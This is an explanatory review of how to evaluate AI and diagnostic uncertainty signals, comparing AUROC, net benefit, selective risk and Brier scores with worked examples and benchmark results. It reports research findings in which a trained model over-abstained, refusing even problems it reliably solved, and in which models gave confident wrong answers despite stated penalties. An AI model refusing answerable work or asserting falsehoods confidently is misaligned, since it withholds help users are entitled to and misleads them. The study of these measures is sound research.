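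In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues object that selective risk ignores the cases a system does not answer, so it tends to keep falling as the system answers less, which wrongly suggests that the system should always abstain. They instead add the model's errors on the cases it keeps to the doctors' errors on the cases it refers, and plot the total against coverage.

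Researchers tested referral to doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, so the researchers knew how doctors would perform on any case a model referred. Doctors also made more errors where the model was uncertain, but they were more accurate than the model when its confidence fell below a certain level. The best policy was for the model to refer some cases and decide the rest itself. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system improved F1 by about 4 percent over both doctors alone and models alone, while using 75 percent less of the doctors' time. Referring more cases than the optimum made the results worse, even though the score did not penalise using the doctors' time.

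The standard measures were a poor guide to which method worked best with doctors. On test data from the hospitals and machines used for training, the SVGD method had the highest AUROC for detecting the model's errors, 0.798, but the lowest combined F1 averaged over coverage from 50 to 100 percent. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment of the model's probabilities, had an AUROC of only 0.740 but gave the best combined system at its optimal coverage. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test set had just 278 patients and the averaged F1 scores were very close together. SVGD also had the least accurate classifier, which lowers its combined score however good its signal is.

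Researchers on learning to defer include the expert reviewer in training as well as evaluation. They train a system on cases with both the correct answer and the expert's decision, and penalize it for the expert's mistakes whenever it defers. The system can then learn to compare its own chance of being right with the expert's on each case, which amounts to using the rule above with a separate h for every case. It may keep a question it has only a 60 percent chance of getting right if the expert would probably do worse, and defer one at 90 percent if the expert is nearly certain to know. A measure of how well the system ranks its own errors would count both decisions against it. The drawback is that training requires expert decisions on a large number of cases.

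### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

Most LLM benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This amounts to setting t at zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used all-or-nothing grading, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

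They propose stating the answer-or-abstain utility in the instructions of existing benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns none. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) Some exams for people work similarly, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine, and the American SAT once did too.

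Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does in use, but consider this impractical for a benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user. They argue that stating the threshold is fairer, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. When the penalty is hidden, whether a model that answers often outscores one that often abstains depends on the threshold. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Such a benchmark therefore tests whether a model can adjust, and a company would still have to work out its own t.

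The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls these instructions "open rubrics" and tests them on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using short factual questions from SimpleQA. The instructions described the same incentive as a reward, with one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy because it removed some correct answers along with the errors, but it improved all four models' scores under the open rubrics at every threshold.

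Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that deducts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer and refusals are not penalized, so the score is the net benefit at t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

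That threshold suits only some uses. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while another gets 30 right and 3 wrong and declines the rest. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the first model scores 30 and the second 27. If an error loses nine points, the first scores −210 and the second 3. The current version of the benchmark also ranks models by hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Argon is first with 4 percent on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. But a model could get a perfect hallucination rate by refusing every question, so the net score is a better guide to usefulness.

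### Do models respond to the stated penalty?

If models adjusted to a stated penalty for wrong answers, a company could simply put its own penalty in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do adjust, using a method called RiskEval. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and "ABSTAIN" earned zero. They also asked for a confidence level with each answer. The best confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), but the models had to work that out themselves. As the researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100, this threshold rose from about 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder.

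The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 times the reward for a correct answer. Their accuracy and stated confidence also changed little. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a simple program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the best threshold. The table shows the results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties.

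| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The outside threshold improved the score of all ten models on this benchmark, but every score was still negative, so always abstaining would have beaten them all with a score of zero. The main problem was overconfidence, since a program can't withhold a wrong answer that the model states with 99 percent confidence. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because it was less confident, so the program withheld nearly all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were better calibrated, three of the ten scored slightly above zero at high penalties. On GSM8K, the threshold slightly lowered the score of GPT-5-nano,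 which was underconfident there.

In other studies, models responded more to the stakes. The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates a model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. This threshold can differ from the one the model is told to use. Moon notes that in this work GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the stated threshold was only 10 percent.

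Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. The *Nature* paper's instructions stated the threshold, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty. But Moon used the *Nature* wording on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not follow the threshold either. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged. The models were mostly reacting to the reply format, but a developer who saw only the 91 percent might conclude that they were abstaining because mistakes were heavily penalized.

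The ability to follow a threshold may therefore depend on the model, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. A company using a newer model would have to test it at several thresholds and check that it answers less often as t rises.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to keep the threshold out of the prompt. The model answers every question, a signal gives each answer a probability of being correct, and a program sends the answers with a probability of at least t. Raising t therefore cannot increase the number of answers sent. Moon tried this with P(True), using questions with known answers to convert the raw scores into realistic probabilities. The program sent 46 percent of answers at t = 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At 0.5, its net benefit was about 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the models made the decision using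 the "I abstain" line. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of.

An outside threshold controls how many answers the company sends, but whether they are worth sending depends on the probabilities. Without the conversion step, P(True) did worse at t = 0.75 than always abstaining. The same happened when Moon fitted the conversion on general trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a different set of factual questions. The company therefore needs labelled examples from its own use, though it may not need many. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at t = 0.75, but 200 were enough.

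Developers can also try to train a model to decide when to abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, with a fixed penalty for wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model was initially right about 70 percent of the time, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. After training at a quarter of that penalty, it abstained on 1 to 3 percent of problems. At four times the break-even penalty, or 9.4, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. A penalty of 9.4 implies a threshold of 0.90, so the model should have kept answering the problems it could reliably solve.

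Training does not always fail in this way. Moon cites work in which models trained separately for each penalty beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a way to train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, and notes that an earlier attempt did not make the model behave differently at different thresholds. Other researchers leave the answering model unchanged and improve the filter. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered more trivia questions with a separate selector than with the original calibrated filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong.

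An outside threshold is useful when the harm from a wrong answer changes, because a company can adjust it without retraining the model. If the company starts using its assistant for refunds as well as general questions, a wrong answer may do 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, instead of nine times. The company can then raise t from 0.90 to 0.95 and use the answers it has already labelled to calculate which signal has the highest net benefit at the new threshold.

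## When do AUROC and net benefit choose different signals?

The signal with the highest net benefit often has the highest AUROC too, but a company that looks only at AUROC can choose a signal that does more harm than good. This can happen when errors are much rarer in use than on the benchmark.

### Two signals at two error rates

Suppose a developer has to choose between two signals that either flag an output or leave it alone. Signal A flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 20 percent of right ones, while signal B flags 50 percent of wrong outputs and 2 percent of right ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of right outputs it leaves alone), so it is 0.80 for A and 0.74 for B.

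The company that will use the signal has a review threshold of 0.1, meaning it would accept nine needless reviews to catch one error. The table gives the net benefit of flagging when 30 percent of outputs are wrong, as on a hard benchmark, and when 1 percent are wrong, as in routine use.

| Policy | AUROC | Net benefit, 30% wrong | Net benefit, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.80 | 0.224 | −0.014 |
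| Signal B | 0.74 | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| Review everything | 0.50 | 0.222 | −0.100 |
| Review nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

On the benchmark, A is the best policy, but only slightly better than reviewing everything. In use, the company would be better off with no signal than with A, and B is the only policy with a positive net benefit. A's AUROC is 0.80 in both settings, so it doesn't reflect this change.

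At a 1 percent error rate, A's extra false alarms outweigh the extra errors it catches. Of every 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. A catches 80 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms, while B catches 50 and raises 198. Using A instead of B therefore catches 30 more errors but adds 1,782 needless reviews, or about 59 per extra error caught, when the company would accept only nine. At a 30 percent error rate, A catches 900 more errors than B and adds 1,260 needless reviews, or 1.4 per extra error caught, which is well within the company's limit.

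With these two signals and a review threshold of 0.1, the best policy changes three times as errors become more common. The company should review nothing if the error rate is below about 0.4 percent, use B from there to about 6 percent, use A from 6 to about 31 percent, and review everything above that.

Switching from AUROC to net benefit doesn't solve the problem if the developer uses the benchmark's error rate, because A has the higher net benefit there too. The developer has to put the error rate expected in use into the formula:

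Net benefit = sensitivity × π − false positive rate × (1 − π) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

This assumes that the signal's sensitivity and false positive rate will be the same in use as on the benchmark. They may differ, for instance if the benchmark's errors are easier to spot.

### When the two measures agree

A is better than B when the errors it additionally catches are worth more than the false alarms it additionally raises. Rearranging the formula gives the condition:

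extra sensitivity / extra false positive rate > (1 − π)/π × p_t/(1 − p_t)

The left side is 0.30/0.18, or 1.67, at any error rate, while the right side rises from 0.26 when 30 percent of outputs are wrong to 11 when 1 percent are.

The right side also shows where to set the cutoff for a signal with many possible scores. Rousson and Zumbrunn showed that net benefit is highest where the slope of the ROC curve equals a value that depends on the base rate and the threshold, as Chi and Birbil (2026) recount in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. Lowering the cutoff moves the user up and to the right along the curve, which raises net benefit as long as the slope exceeds that value.

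The required slope is steep when errors are rare or reviews take a lot of time or money, so only the bottom left of the curve matters. The top right matters when errors are common and missing one is very harmful. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, including parts where a particular user would never operate.

Suppose two signals score the same answers, and one's ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. For any cutoff on the lower curve, the upper curve has a point with the same false positive rate and at least as much sensitivity. The upper signal's AUROC is therefore at least as high, and so is its best net benefit at every threshold and every error rate. If users set their cutoffs optimally, the two measures can't rank these signals in opposite orders.

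When both signals use their optimal cutoffs, AUROC and net benefit can therefore rank them differently only if their ROC curves cross. Signals A and B each have only one cutoff, so each curve consists of two straight lines that join the cutoff's point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 14 percent, with B's higher before that and A's higher after.

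A poorly chosen cutoff can make AUROC and net benefit rank signals differently even when the ROC curves don't cross. The ten scored answers used earlier to draw an ROC curve have an AUROC of 0.79. At a review threshold of 0.5, a user who treats the scores as probabilities of error flags the five answers that score at least 0.5. Three are wrong and two are right, so the net benefit is 0.1. If the developer halves all the scores, the ROC curve and AUROC stay the same, but the highest score is now 0.475. The user flags nothing, and the net benefit falls to zero.

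One signal can also have a higher AUROC than another when neither is worth using. Every ROC curve starts at flagging nothing, and if the required slope is steeper than any part of either curve, flagging nothing is the best cutoff for both signals. At an error rate of 0.3 percent, for example, the company needs a slope of about 37. B's curve has a slope of 25 at its steepest and A's only 4, so the company should ignore both signals, even though their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.74.

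The link from net benefit to discrimination is firmer. Chi and Birbil prove that as a model's average net benefit over a set of thresholds rises, so does the lowest possible value of a measure based on its ROC curve. A signal therefore needs some discrimination to be useful.

### Comparing systems that give different answers

The argument about ROC curves applies only to signals that score the same answers. Researchers often compare the AUROCs of two models' confidence scores, but each model gets different questions right and wrong. Estienne and colleagues argue that this is the same as comparing two signals on different datasets. One model may have the higher AUROC because its errors are easier to detect.

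Their own results on 455 trivia questions, whose answers they marked by hand, show how misleading such a comparison can be. Using the probability of the whole answer as the signal, Qwen3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.923 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.855. But Qwen got 25.1 percent of the questions wrong and Gemini only 6.4 percent. At an acceptance threshold of 0.5, a company that sent every Gemini answer without using a signal would have a net benefit of 0.87. With Qwen, it could not get above 0.75 even if it used a perfect signal to withhold every wrong answer. Gemini without a signal has a higher net benefit than Qwen with a perfect one up to an acceptance threshold of nearly 0.75.

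Ye and colleagues point out that when one system handles several kinds of task, a signal can have a lower AUROC on the mixture than on any of the tasks alone. If uncertainty scores are generally higher on one task than on another, correct outputs from the first can get higher scores than wrong outputs from the second.

Net benefit at a fixed cutoff doesn't have this problem, because true and false positives add up across tasks. If 70 percent of a company's function calls come from a task where the signal has a net benefit of 0.05, and 30 percent from one where it has 0.10, the total is 0.065. In the function-calling study, however, mixing the tasks made little difference to AUROC. The summed log-probabilities had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on the four separate tasks and 0.76 on all of them combined.

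### Hand's critique and the replies

Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC implicitly assumes how bad each kind of mistake is, and that this assumption changes from one model to the next. Hand considers this a more serious flaw than AUROC's unreliability when curves cross. AUROC still seems objective because the user doesn't have to state the assumption.

Flores and colleagues express the argument as a formula. Let c be the cost of a needless review and 1 − c the cost of a missed error. If the scores are calibrated probabilities of error, the cheapest policy is to flag every output with a score of at least c, so c is also the review threshold. Let R(c) be the average cost per output under this policy. Then

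AUROC = 1 − average R(c) / (2π(1 − π))

To calculate the average, an analyst would set the cost c to the model's score for each output in turn, work out R(c) each time, and take the mean.

Suppose half of all outputs are wrong. One signal gives a score of 0.9 to half the outputs and 0.1 to the rest, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4, and both are calibrated. The average R(c) is 0.05 for the first signal and 0.20 for the second, so the formula gives AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.60, the same as counting pairs. But the two averages use different values of c. The first uses c = 0.1, where a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless review, and c = 0.9, where the needless review is nine times as bad. The second uses 0.4 and 0.6, where one mistake is only 1.5 times as bad as the other. The harm from sending a customer a wrong answer doesn't change when the company switches signals, so Hand considers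 the comparison incoherent. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages over the same distribution of c for every model.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They showed that AUROC also corresponds to an average loss in which the costs do not depend on the model. The disagreement comes down to how the user sets the cutoff. Hand assumes that the user finds the best cutoff for each cost. In the reply, the user ignores the costs and sets the cutoff at the score of a randomly chosen output, so every share of flagged outputs from none to all is equally likely. The average share of outputs that the user either misses or flags needlessly is then

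1/2 − π(1 − π) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

For the ten scored answers, this average is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for a random signal and 0.26 for a perfect one. Even the perfect signal has a high average because the user usually flags too many or too few outputs.

Both interpretations are mathematically sound. The reply shows that AUROC is coherent, but the user it describes isn't much like a company that knows its costs. A company that flags about 5 percent of its drafts has little interest in how well the signal would perform if it flagged 60 percent.

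Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later drew the more practical conclusion that analysts should set thresholds by a method that fits what they know about the conditions of use, and then compare expected losses. A user who knows the loss from each type of error would choose the same signal this way as by net benefit. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals π − R(c)/(1 − c), so among signals for the same outputs, the one with the lowest expected loss always has the highest net benefit.

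### What AUROC is good for

The developer of a new signal often doesn't know who will use it, how often their systems will be wrong or how much harm a mistake will do. Net benefit at a single threshold would then be rather arbitrary, and a researcher could pick the threshold at which a favoured signal scores best. AUROC doesn't require any of this information. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can also use it to identify a promising signal whose raw scores are unusable as probabilities.

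Flores and colleagues think AUROC is also useful when a decision-maker will act on a limited number of top-ranked cases but doesn't yet know how many.

AUROC is also useful for comparing conditions with different base rates. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects the chance that its answer is right or its willingness to stand by the answer. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Kumaran asked them only afterwards whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Using the same answers, Kumaran then calculated each signal's AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right and its AUROC for predicting whether the model would stand by it.

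Confidence stated as a verbal label predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.05 to 0.26. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. The token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels.

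Net benefit would have been a poor measure for this experiment. Accuracy ranged from 29 to 65 percent and the abstention rate from 6 to 83 percent, so differences in net benefit would have reflected how common each outcome was as well as what the confidence measured. Kumaran chose AUROC because it is independent of base rates, accuracy and calibration. The experiment also had no real user whose losses from wrong answers and abstentions could have determined a threshold.

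### Medical exam questions

Published results rarely include net benefit, but some contain enough information to calculate it. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 four-option questions. A decision model picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each, instead of writing text. They report each model's AUROC, how many answers it gave a probability of at least 0.90, and how many of those were wrong.

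These counts are enough to calculate the net benefit of accepting answers at t = 0.9, where each wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. The last column of the table gives the results for eight of the models. These results are not in the paper.

| Model | AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Net benefit at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 862 | 15 | 0.57 |
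| Decider V1.1 27B | 0.901 | 934 | 29 | 0.53 |
| Clef | 0.865 | 804 | 28 | 0.43 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 965 | 77 | 0.21 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 0.825 | 662 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 907 | 110 | −0.07 |
| Clef Omni | 0.806 | 477 | 27 | 0.18 |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 193 | 6 | 0.11 |

AUROC and net benefit mostly agree. The 13 models form 78 pairs, two of which have equal AUROCs. In 66 of the other 76 pairs, the model with the higher AUROC also has the higher net benefit. The four models with the highest AUROCs also have the four highest net benefits, though in a different order.

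The exceptions could still matter to a hospital. Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but Clef has twice the net benefit. Mercury Decide has a higher AUROC than Microsoft-Decision-1 and is more accurate overall (85 percent against 80), but its net benefit is lower. It gives 303 more right answers but also 41 more wrong ones, or 7.4 extra right answers for each extra wrong one, and the threshold requires nine. Abstaining on every question would be better than using Solar Decide or either of two models outside the table, Drex v1.5 and Solar Decide Flash.

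Solar Decide is overconfident. Its 1,017 answers with a probability of at least 0.90 had an average probability of 0.979, but only 89.2 percent were right, just below the break-even point. JEV's average was almost the same, 0.982, and 98.3 percent of its answers were right. Freyer and colleagues used the probabilities exactly as the models returned them, so a stricter cutoff or recalibration could change the order, and the table doesn't show which model would then be best.

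Some of the gaps are also too small to be reliable. If we assume that the questions and the two models' results are independent, the 0.05 difference between Mercury Decide and Microsoft-Decision-1 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance. Solar Decide's result is within one standard error of zero. The 0.22 gap between Clef and Mercury Decide is much more convincing, at almost three times its standard error.

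Estienne and colleagues' objection applies here too, because each model gave its own answers. A hospital would also want to know whether it needs a decision model at all. Freyer and colleagues tested ordinary LLMs on the same questions, and the most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort, got 1,233 right and 40 wrong. Accepting all its answers, with no signal, has a net benefit of 0.69 at t = 0.9, higher than that of any decision model in the study. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 33 times as much per question as JEV, but still less than a tenth of a cent.

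### A dollar example from coding agents

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The programs' AUROCs varied from run to run. To see what such a difference would be worth to a business, the researchers took two of the models, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.747, and imagined a team that sees a million cases a month, 1 percent of them positive. A false alarm costs $10 and a missed case costs $100.

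The table shows how many positive cases each model would catch if the team could review a fixed number of cases a month. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the gain over reviewing nothing.

| Cases reviewed | Caught, AUROC 0.770 | Caught, AUROC 0.747 | Gain, AUROC 0.770 | Gain, AUROC 0.747 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | −$51,000 | −$58,000 |
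| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | −$591,000 | −$619,000 |

The model with the lower AUROC is better when the team reviews 5,000 cases, and the model with the higher AUROC is better at the two larger numbers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use this reversal to argue against converting a difference in AUROC into money. Comparing both models with reviewing nothing strengthens their argument, because at the two larger numbers the team would lose money with either model. At these costs, a review is worthwhile only if the case has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being positive, and most cases in the two larger groups fall well short of that.

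The example is only an illustration. Its models predict flight delays rather than judge AI outputs, and the researchers selected and scored them on the same data. They also assumed that only the share of late flights would differ from the test data, where it was half.

### Withholding the most doubtful function calls

In the function-calling study, the ranking of two signals depends on how many calls the system may withhold. Ye and colleagues measured this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the errors a signal removes with those a perfect signal would remove, averaged over all rejection rates up to a chosen limit. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Unlike net benefit, the ratio doesn't include costs, but it does focus on the outputs a system would actually withhold.

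| Signal | AUROC | Ratio, up to 30% withheld | Ratio, up to 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probabilities | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy adapted to code | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Summed log-probabilities, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Adapted semantic entropy beats the ordinary summed log-probabilities at the 30 percent limit, reversing their AUROC order, but falls slightly behind at 50 percent. The evidence for a real reversal is weak. The ratios have standard errors of about 0.05 for a typical model, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the signals. Semantic entropy was ahead at the 30 percent limit on all eight sets of answerable requests, but the sets overlap, so these results are not independent. On the two sets that included requests the model could not fulfil with the available functions, the log-probabilities were at least as good at that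 limit.

The third signal sums log-probabilities only over tokens where the model has a real choice, such as a function's name or an argument's value. Compared with the sum over all tokens, this raised the ratio on all ten sets at both limits, but Ye and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they compared AUROCs model by model. They explain that AUROC covers the whole range of scores, while the ratio depends on the order of the most doubtful calls, where this signal improves. Its average score is still the best in all three columns, so a developer choosing among these signals by AUROC would have picked the right one.

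## What can be reported when the cost of an error is not known?

A developer who doesn't know how harmful an error will be can publish the whole decision curve and let users look up their own thresholds. The developer can instead average over many thresholds and publish a single number. This makes signals easier to compare, but any average weights the thresholds, and those weights amount to an assumption about how harmful errors are.

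### A curve or an average

Of the two yes-or-no signals compared earlier, signal A flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 20 percent of right ones, while signal B flags 50 percent and 2 percent. The table gives the net benefit of flagging if 10 percent of outputs are wrong and users' review thresholds range from 5 to 25 percent.

| Review threshold | Signal A | Signal B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
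| 5% | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.048 | 0.047 | −0.059 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.046 | −0.125 |
| 25% | 0.020 | 0.044 | −0.200 |

The average over this range is about 0.047 for both signals, which gives no reason to prefer either. But for a user with a threshold of 5 percent, A is clearly better, and reviewing everything is better than using B. For a user with a threshold of 25 percent, B is better, with more than twice the net benefit of A.

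An average is more useful when someone has to pick one signal for all users or rank dozens of them. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, suggest a weighted average for comparing decision curves that cross. The unweighted area under the curve treats thresholds as evenly spread among patients, which they consider unrealistic because people tend to have low thresholds for dangerous diseases. They instead weight the area by an estimate of how thresholds are distributed.

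The estimate comes from past decisions. A patient who had the operation at a predicted risk of 15 percent had a threshold of at most 15 percent, and one who declined at that risk had a higher threshold. An iterative calculation combines many such decisions into a distribution. In simulations where one model was better, comparing the weighted areas detected the difference 53 to 79 percent of the time, depending on its size. Comparing the curves point by point detected it 31 to 61 percent of the time.

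This method assumes that people acted on the predicted risk. A company could try it on records of which AI answers its employees checked, but only if the employees used the confidence scores to decide which ones to check.

Chi and Birbil showed that a high average net benefit guarantees some discrimination. But better discrimination does not raise the lowest possible average net benefit. For example, a signal that scores every wrong output 0.99 and every right one 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, yet a user with any threshold up to 0.98 would review every output.

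### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are also averages over costs, although their usual formulas don't include costs. Both average R(c), the cost per output from Hand's critique of AUROC, over review thresholds c. A user with threshold c loses c from a needless review and 1 − c from a missed error. Flores and colleagues call R(c) the regret because it is zero for a perfect signal.

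Suppose a signal gives a wrong output a 20 percent probability of error. Users with thresholds up to 0.20 flag it, and everyone else misses the error and loses 1 − c. The average loss over all values of c from 0 to 1 is 0.32. The Brier score for this output is (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64, which is exactly twice as much. The same relation holds for any set of outputs:

Brier score = 2 × average of R(c), with every c from 0 to 1 weighted equally

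Log loss averages the same regret with different weights:

Log loss = ∫ R(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1

Log loss has a weight of 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01 or 0.99, so it depends much more on users for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Its weights are even on a logarithmic scale of odds, so thresholds with odds from 1:1,000 to 1:100 count as much as those with odds from 1:10 to 1:1.

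Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. A user who knows the true probability makes the best possible decision at every threshold in the average, so no other probability can lower the expected regret.

The weights may still be a poor match for the review thresholds of the people who will use the signal. If those thresholds lie between 5 and 20 percent, only 15 percent of the Brier score's weight falls in that range. Half of the weight falls above 50 percent, where a needless review is considered worse than a missed error.

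### When the Brier score favours the wrong test

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives examples where this leads to a bad choice. In one, a fifth of patients have a condition that is fatal if doctors miss it but easy to cure if they find it early, so doctors would want a sensitive test. The Brier scores below treat a positive test as a predicted risk of 1 and a negative test as a risk of 0. Lower scores are better.

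| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 95% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Test with 50% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the more specific test higher, even though that test misses half the cases, and it ranks treating no one far above treating everyone. Net benefit at a 5 percent threshold reverses both rankings. The two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20 percent, and the more specific test is better at higher thresholds. The Brier score therefore gives four-fifths of its weight to thresholds where the more specific test is better, although no sensible doctor would use those thresholds here.

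Using more realistic probabilities doesn't remove the problem. When Assel and colleagues replaced the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 with the actual share of patients who had the disease after each test result, the specific test still had the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139. They also compared two models with the same AUROC, one that overestimated risk and one that underestimated it. The underestimating model had the better Brier score, 0.154 against 0.171, but at a 5 percent threshold the overestimating model had the higher net benefit, 0.158 against 0.148.

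Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses a simpler case. If an event has a true probability of 10 percent, the expected Brier score is 0.100 for a prediction of zero and 0.1125 for a prediction of 25 percent. The prediction of zero scores better because it is closer to 10 percent. But a user with a threshold of 5 percent should act, and would do so only with the prediction of 25 percent.

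Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should adopt a test, or which of two tests they should use. They accept that it measures the overall quality of predictions, and they have used it themselves to compare versions of a model early in development.

### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

Flores and colleagues read this as an objection to averaging over implausible thresholds, and reply that the average can leave them out. An analyst chooses a lowest plausible threshold a and a highest one b, just as for a decision curve, and then calculates a bounded Brier score:

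1. Raise every score below a to a, and lower every score above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score.
3. Subtract the Brier score that a perfect signal would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average regret between a and b. For the two tests in the table, an interval of 5 to 20 percent gives 0.118 for the sensitive test and 0.185 for the specific one, so the sensitive test now has the lower average regret. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, their bounded score ranked the options similarly to net benefit at 5 percent.

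The bounded score is still proper, but it no longer rewards accuracy outside the interval. With a lower limit of 0.05, scores of 0.01 and 0.04 count as the same, which is reasonable because nobody with a plausible threshold would act differently on them.

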